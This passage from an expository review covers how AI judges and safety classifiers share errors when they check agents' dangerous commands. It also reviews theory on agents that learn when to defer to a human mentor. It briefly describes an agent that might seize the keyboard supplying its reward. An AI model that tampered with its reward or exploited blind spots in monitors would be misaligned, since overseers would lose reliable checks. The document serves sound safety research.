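*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports a more reassuring result, that the bias is generally small when the shared influence on the tests is moderate. This can be tested on real data from the experiment with planted prompts, where the right answer is known. The testers' and the classifier's decisions were only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.09. Suppose an analyst did not know how many dangerous commands there were, only that the testers caught 143, the classifier 937 and both of them 137. Assuming independence, the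 analyst would estimate the classifier's sensitivity as 137/143, or 96%, the share of the testers' catches that it also caught. The true figure was 89%. Since 800 commands were caught only by the classifier and 6 only by the testers, the same assumption implies that both missed 800 × 6 / 137, or about 35. They actually missed 110, so an error of seven percentage points in sensitivity can hide most of the commands that both missed.

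AI judges seem to share errors to a greater extent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even greater loss, with nine judges amounting to two effective votes. It compares the accuracy of a majority vote with that of a simulated vote in which the judges err independently, after accounting for some items being hard for everyone.

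Choosing another kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it gives the same answer itself.

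Some conclusions about error rates require neither labels nor the assumption that judges err independently. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every combination of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including combinations with shared errors. The simplest case uses only disagreement. The testers and the classifier gave different answers on 806 of the 1,053 planted commands, and one of them must have been wrong each time, so at least one had an error rate of 38% or more. Disagreement can show that there is a problem, but not which of the two is responsible. Complete agreement would be consistent with both being right or both being wrong.

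Separating those possibilities requires correct answers for at least some cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to measure the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. Planted cases could provide part of that set, and careful human review of randomly chosen actions could provide the rest. The reviewers should work without seeing the AI judges' verdicts, which may lead them to adopt the same errors.

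## Learning when to ask for help without seeing outcomes

Experts can guide a system while it runs, as well as grade it afterwards. Learning theorists study agents that decide at each step whether to act alone or ask a trusted mentor, who shows what they would do. Under certain assumptions, theorists can prove that such an agent causes little more harm than its mentor would, even though it never sees an outcome and asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

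### Risks that multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any harm that nobody can repair, including a serious medical error. In their model, an agent receives one input at each of T steps, such as a request to tidy up some files. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff of a step, μ, is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all the steps is the product

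**μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.**

The agent never observes these payoffs. This is realistic because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. A reckless command that does no damage looks much the same afterwards as a safe one.

Most learning theory adds up losses and requires only that the average loss per step shrinks over time. That standard is too weak when a single error can be fatal. With a 1 in 10,000 risk of such an error at every step, the average payoff is 0.9999, but the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of surviving that many steps, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

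Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's. They look for an algorithm whose regret and share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as T grows.

### Why asking rarely can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee avoiding catastrophe while asking for help on a vanishing share of steps. The worst-case regret of an agent that asks this rarely approaches 1, meaning that in some environments it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

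The proof constructs such an environment. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range consists of many equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section. The safe action varies between sections without a pattern, so the agent can't use advice about one section to choose an action in another.

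Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections get no advice, and the agent will guess wrong in about half of them, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. If the risk of catastrophe from a wrong action peaks at 1 in 20,000, it averages 1 in 40,000. That risk is small for each action, but over 450,000 of them the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about e^(−450,000/40,000), or one in 77,000.

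### When asking works

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by making two assumptions. One is that the mentor follows a fixed rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Theorists often measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class has a rule matching every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "run every command with a score below some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule runs a high-scoring command and blocks a lower-scoring one. The environment with 10,000 unrelated sections needs a class with a VC dimension of 10,000. The result also requires that inputs are reasonably spread out, so that an adversary cannot choose each one exactly. This condition is unnecessary if the class is simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

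The other assumption, called local generalization, is that advice about one case carries over to similar cases. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′,

**|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.**

If L is 1, using advice from a case at a distance of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of rules that approximates the whole class, and gives them all equal weight.
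2. At each step, it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability. After such a question, it reduces the weight of the rules that would have acted differently.
3. If it has not asked, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks up the action that this rule would take.
4. It searches its stored cases for the most similar one in which the mentor took that action. If even this case is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor, follows the advice and stores the new case.
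5. Otherwise, it takes the action.

The random questions, which resemble random audits, limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. For a million steps with one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1 and L equal to 1, the recommended settings are a 10% chance of a random question and a maximum distance of 1/10,000. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 1/10,000 to the risk, so the total added risk is about 1%. It asks roughly 100,000 random questions and up to 10,000 about unfamiliar cases.

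The algorithm's deferral threshold is a distance rather than a risk score, and it can be set without any outcomes. Because the algorithm never uses the payoffs, its guarantee holds for every kind of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including kinds nobody anticipated.

But the agent cannot check whether local generalization holds. The mentor's answers would not reveal whether L was 1 or 100. The algorithm would ask the same questions and take the same actions either way, but the bound on the added risk would be 1% if L were 1 and 100% if L were 100.

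*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) discusses X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size alone would wrongly treat the two as similar. Plaut and colleagues argue that a better description of the images would place these cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar cases, which they acknowledge is a major unsolved problem.

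### Actions that change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it misses actions that do no immediate damage but lead to a worse situation. Such mistakes matter for AI agents. For example, an agent might delete the only backup of a database and then handle every later request as well as anyone could without a backup. In the 2025 model, the agent and the mentor start in the same situation and then each face the results of their own actions, so the agent's regret includes the loss of the backup.

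Without a mentor, no algorithm can guarantee good results in this setting. Plaut and colleagues show this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low ones. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and then it's too late to switch. A mentor can show the agent the better action first.

Their main theorem describes an agent that earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor and asks on an ever smaller share of steps, again without observing any rewards. The proof has three parts:

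- It takes an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the mentor's action at every step and converts it into one that receives the action only after occasional random questions.
- It adds the distance check, which produces an agent that avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.
- It shows that any agent with this guarantee also earns almost as much reward as the mentor.

The last part holds even though an agent that does nothing also avoids many catastrophes, because the guarantee covers all admissible payoffs at once. In the proof, ending up in situations that the mentor would have avoided can therefore count as a catastrophe. An agent that avoids all such catastrophes must end up in much the same situations as the mentor, and so earn similar rewards.

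The algorithm asks many questions. If n numbers describe each situation, the total grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. With one dimension and a million steps, this is about 32,000 questions, or 3% of steps. With ten dimensions it is about 530,000, more than half. The share in ten dimensions would fall to 1% only after 10^44 steps. These figures again leave out constants, but a useful description of a computer system surely needs more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest an initial set of recorded decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions.

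In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor. On each input, the agent can do nothing, for a reward of zero, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but may be hugely negative. If the inputs can be extreme enough, an agent that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can learn safely whether to act. Otherwise, the agent can learn by acting only on inputs close to one where it knows acting is beneficial. However, it learns from the rewards of its actions, so without a mentor it has to see outcomes.

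### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020) take a different approach to unfamiliar dangers in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent considers many world-models, each predicting what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after any series of actions. The agent assigns each model a probability and updates it with experience.

The designers choose a level of pessimism, β, between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent keeps the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, and ignores the others. It then chooses the policy π with the best worst case among the models ν that it kept:

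**maximise over π the minimum over ν of V(π, ν),**

where V is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. An agent with β = 0.95 keeps the first three, which add up to 97%, while one with β = 0.98 keeps all four. If only the least probable model predicts that a certain command ruins everything, the more pessimistic agent takes that warning into account and the other does not.

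To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this reward exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy by more than a random positive amount, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

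If the true environment and the mentor's real policy are among the models, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result for events that have never happened. For any such event below a certain computational complexity, the agent's models include one that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before the event cannot distinguish this model from the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or lets the mentor decide. Nobody has to describe the event beforehand or recognise it when it happens.

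How high β must be depends on w, the initial probability of that gloomy model. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

**(1 − β) / w.**

If w is one in 100,000, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. But the designers cannot calculate w for an event they have not thought of. The protection also ends once the event has happened, even if the mentor caused it. If the mentor has leaked an access token once, the theorem gives no guarantee against the agent leaking another. The agent also needs far too much computation to be practical, and the theorems do not bound how long it takes to match the mentor.

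This agent can do better than its mentor because it sees rewards. In one example, a mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. So the reward must measure what people care about. Cohen and Hutter discuss an agent that suspects its reward is a number someone types on a keyboard, and could gain by seizing the keyboard. They expect a pessimistic agent not to seize it, because the agent would also keep a model in which its reward depends on the operators being satisfied. They argue this only informally.

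### Labels that come only from deferred cases

A deferral system that gets a label only when it defers faces a problem known as apple tasting. According to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the name comes from an example by Helmbold and colleagues, first published in 1992, in which someone in a packing plant learns to identify bad apples by sight but can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Deferring a case corresponds to tasting an apple.

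The difficulty of the problem depends on which mistakes stay hidden. Suppose exactly one type of command is dangerous, but the system isn't told which. If it received a label for every command, it would need to make only one mistake. If it receives labels only for deferred commands, it could let the dangerous type through forever, so it has to keep deferring some commands that look harmless. Now suppose exactly one type is harmless. The system can defer everything until a reviewer identifies that type, so it again makes only one mistake, which is deferring the harmless type once.

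Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Apple Tasting* that if some rule in the class labels every case correctly, the smallest achievable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows in proportion to √T, or grows in proportion to T, where T is the number of cases. The √T growth occurs only when some labels are hidden.

Helmbold and colleagues gave a simple way to adapt an ordinary learning algorithm to this setting. If the original makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses, the adapted version makes on average at most

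**M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)**

mistakes. With 10,000 cases, five false alarms and four misses, this is 405 mistakes instead of 9. The formula makes sense if the system defers a random 2% of the cases that it would otherwise let through. That leads to about 200 needless reviews. Each of the four misses also recurs about 50 times before a random review catches it, which makes another 200 mistakes.

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies this kind of random checking to learning from an expert. A classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with a rule of thumb, and the system finds out whether the prediction was right only when the classifier predicts disagreement. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that algorithms can also learn from such feedback without randomness.

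Apple tasting limits the number of misses but treats them all as equally bad. Two hundred misses may be acceptable in a spam filter, but not where any one of them could be a catastrophe. The distance check in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm addresses how bad each mistake is.

### When expert labels arrive late

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deferred cases also wait in a queue before they get a label. A language model gives each answer one of K confidence levels, and the system has to learn from completed reviews how accurate the answers are at each level.

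Excessive trust is much harder to correct than excessive caution, because accepted answers get no label. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.25, so that, ignoring the queue, review is worthwhile whenever accuracy is below 75%. If the true accuracy at some confidence level is 60%, there is still a 22% chance that the first three reviewed answers are all right. A system that estimates accuracy from the average of these reviews would then arrive at 100%, stop deferring at that level and never receive the labels that could correct its estimate.

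The KL-PBD algorithm avoids this by using a lower confidence limit for the accuracy instead of the average. With 100,000 questions planned, three correct answers out of three give a lower limit of about 1%, and the system would need 49 correct answers in a row before it stopped deferring. Apart from logarithmic factors, the extra loss from learning grows at most in proportion to √(K × T), and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

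The experiments used school mathematics, harder mathematics and medical exam questions, and measured confidence by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two language models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much regret as the best version of the algorithm.

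In this model, the experts are always right. If they were fallible, the system would learn how often the language model agrees with them instead of how often it is correct. The lower confidence limit protects against a lucky run of reviews, but not against mistakes that the experts and the language model share.

### Correcting the expert

An expert who makes predictable mistakes can still be useful. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts temperatures that are too high. The paper's algorithm learns such patterns and corrects an expert's answer before using it. On four data streams, three of them based on real temperature or weather records, its average cost was about 2% to 7% lower than that of the best competing method that used the answers unchanged.

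The algorithm can do this because the true outcome arrives after every round, even when the algorithm did not consult an expert. Suppose the expert forecasts 22 degrees and the system forecasts 20. The next day's temperature shows which was closer. Without that temperature, the two-degree gap could mean that the expert is too high or that the system is too low, and a thousand more days with the same gap would not show which.

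In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) allow experts to come and go and their accuracy to change over time. Their system receives feedback on whether the answer it chose was correct, but not on whether the others were. They state explicitly that an expert's reliability can be assessed only against a consistent source of truth.

### The mentor's blind spots

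Methods that learn without outcomes use the mentor's action as the label instead of the outcome. They can correct an agent that departs from what the mentor would do, but they cannot detect when the mentor is wrong.

Suppose the mentor habitually uploads a configuration file that contains an access token. An attacker might copy the token, or nobody else might ever open the file. The mentor notices nothing and gives the same advice either way, so the agent receives the same data and behaves the same way in both cases. Asking more questions would only make the agent copy the habit more reliably, and consulting other mentors with the same habit would not help.

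The agent can have zero regret and still be dangerous. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step, an agent that matches the mentor has a 63% chance of causing one within 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is almost certain to fail eventually. They argue that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

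*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) also considers the case where the learner never sees rewards and the demonstrator may be far from perfect. Its guarantee weakens as the demonstrator's total reward falls further below the best possible. Similarly, treating radiologists' readings as the truth hides the cancers they overlooked.

Real reviewers also differ from the mentor in these models. A mentor shows what they would do, whereas a user answering a permission prompt judges what the agent proposes. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, but presumably few would have typed those commands themselves. Cohen and Hutter similarly point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a complicated series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out. An agent that learns from demonstrations may therefore be safer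 than one that learns from approvals, though demonstrations take more of the mentor's time. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's rule never changes, while the testers became less careful as a session went on.

### Is it enough to match a careful mentor?

When mistakes are irreversible, matching a careful mentor may be the right aim. Suppose the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period. An agent that matches the mentor could reduce its own risk by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it might have to try actions the mentor avoids to do so. Without outcomes or advice, it cannot tell whether such an action is better or disastrous, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent that copies the mentor keeps the mentor's blind spots but adds little new risk.

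This is a good argument for accepting the mentor as a limit on which risks the agent may take, but the agent can still do better work than the mentor. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy in which the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then approach the best possible long-run reward, although the result assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

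The argument is weaker when agents do far more work than any mentor did. A developer who runs 10,000 commands, each with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, has a 99% chance of never causing one. If agents copy this developer perfectly and run 10 million commands, their chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 22,000. The mentor therefore has to be safe enough to run as many commands as the agents will, which is a much higher standard than staying safe over a human career.

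A mentor's good record is not enough to show that the mentor meets this requirement. By the rule of three, 10,000 commands without a catastrophe show only that the risk per command is probably below 3 in 10,000. If the risk were that high, a catastrophe within 10 million commands would be practically certain.
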